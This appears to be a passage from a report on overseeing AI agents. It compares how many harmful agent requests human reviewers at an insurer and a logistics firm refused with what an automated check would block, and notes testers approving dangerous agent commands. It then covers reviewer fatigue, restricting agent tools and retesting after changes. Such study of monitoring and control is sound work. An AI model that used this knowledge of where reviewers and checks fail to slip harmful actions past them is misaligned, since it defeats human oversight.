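The same check could therefore improve one deployment and weaken another. The insurer's reviewers refused 2 of 23 harmful requests. The check would block about 19 at Anthropic's rate and 4 at the rate from the ambiguous tasks, which is more than the reviewers refused in either case, although at the second rate it would also block nearly 2,000 harmless requests. The logistics firm's reviewers refused 24 of 33. The check would block about 27 at Anthropic's rate but only 6 at the rate from the ambiguous tasks, so the firm would risk letting more harmful requests through if it replaced its reviewers with the check.

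Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, task rotation, and shifts for people who oversee agents. These can restore attention, but probably only to the level of a fresh reviewer. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. If fresh reviewers also miss a danger, the team can take away the agent's ability to cause it. Hsu and colleagues list controls for this, including read-only access, caps on payments, and not giving the agent the tool.

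After any of these changes, the old verdict no longer applies, and the team has to test again. Hsu and colleagues would suspend a claim about an agent when its model, tools or controls change in ways that could alter its behaviour. A large improvement takes few tests to detect. If the insurer's new prompts raised its catch rate from 9% to 50%, about 20 new test prompts would probably be enough.
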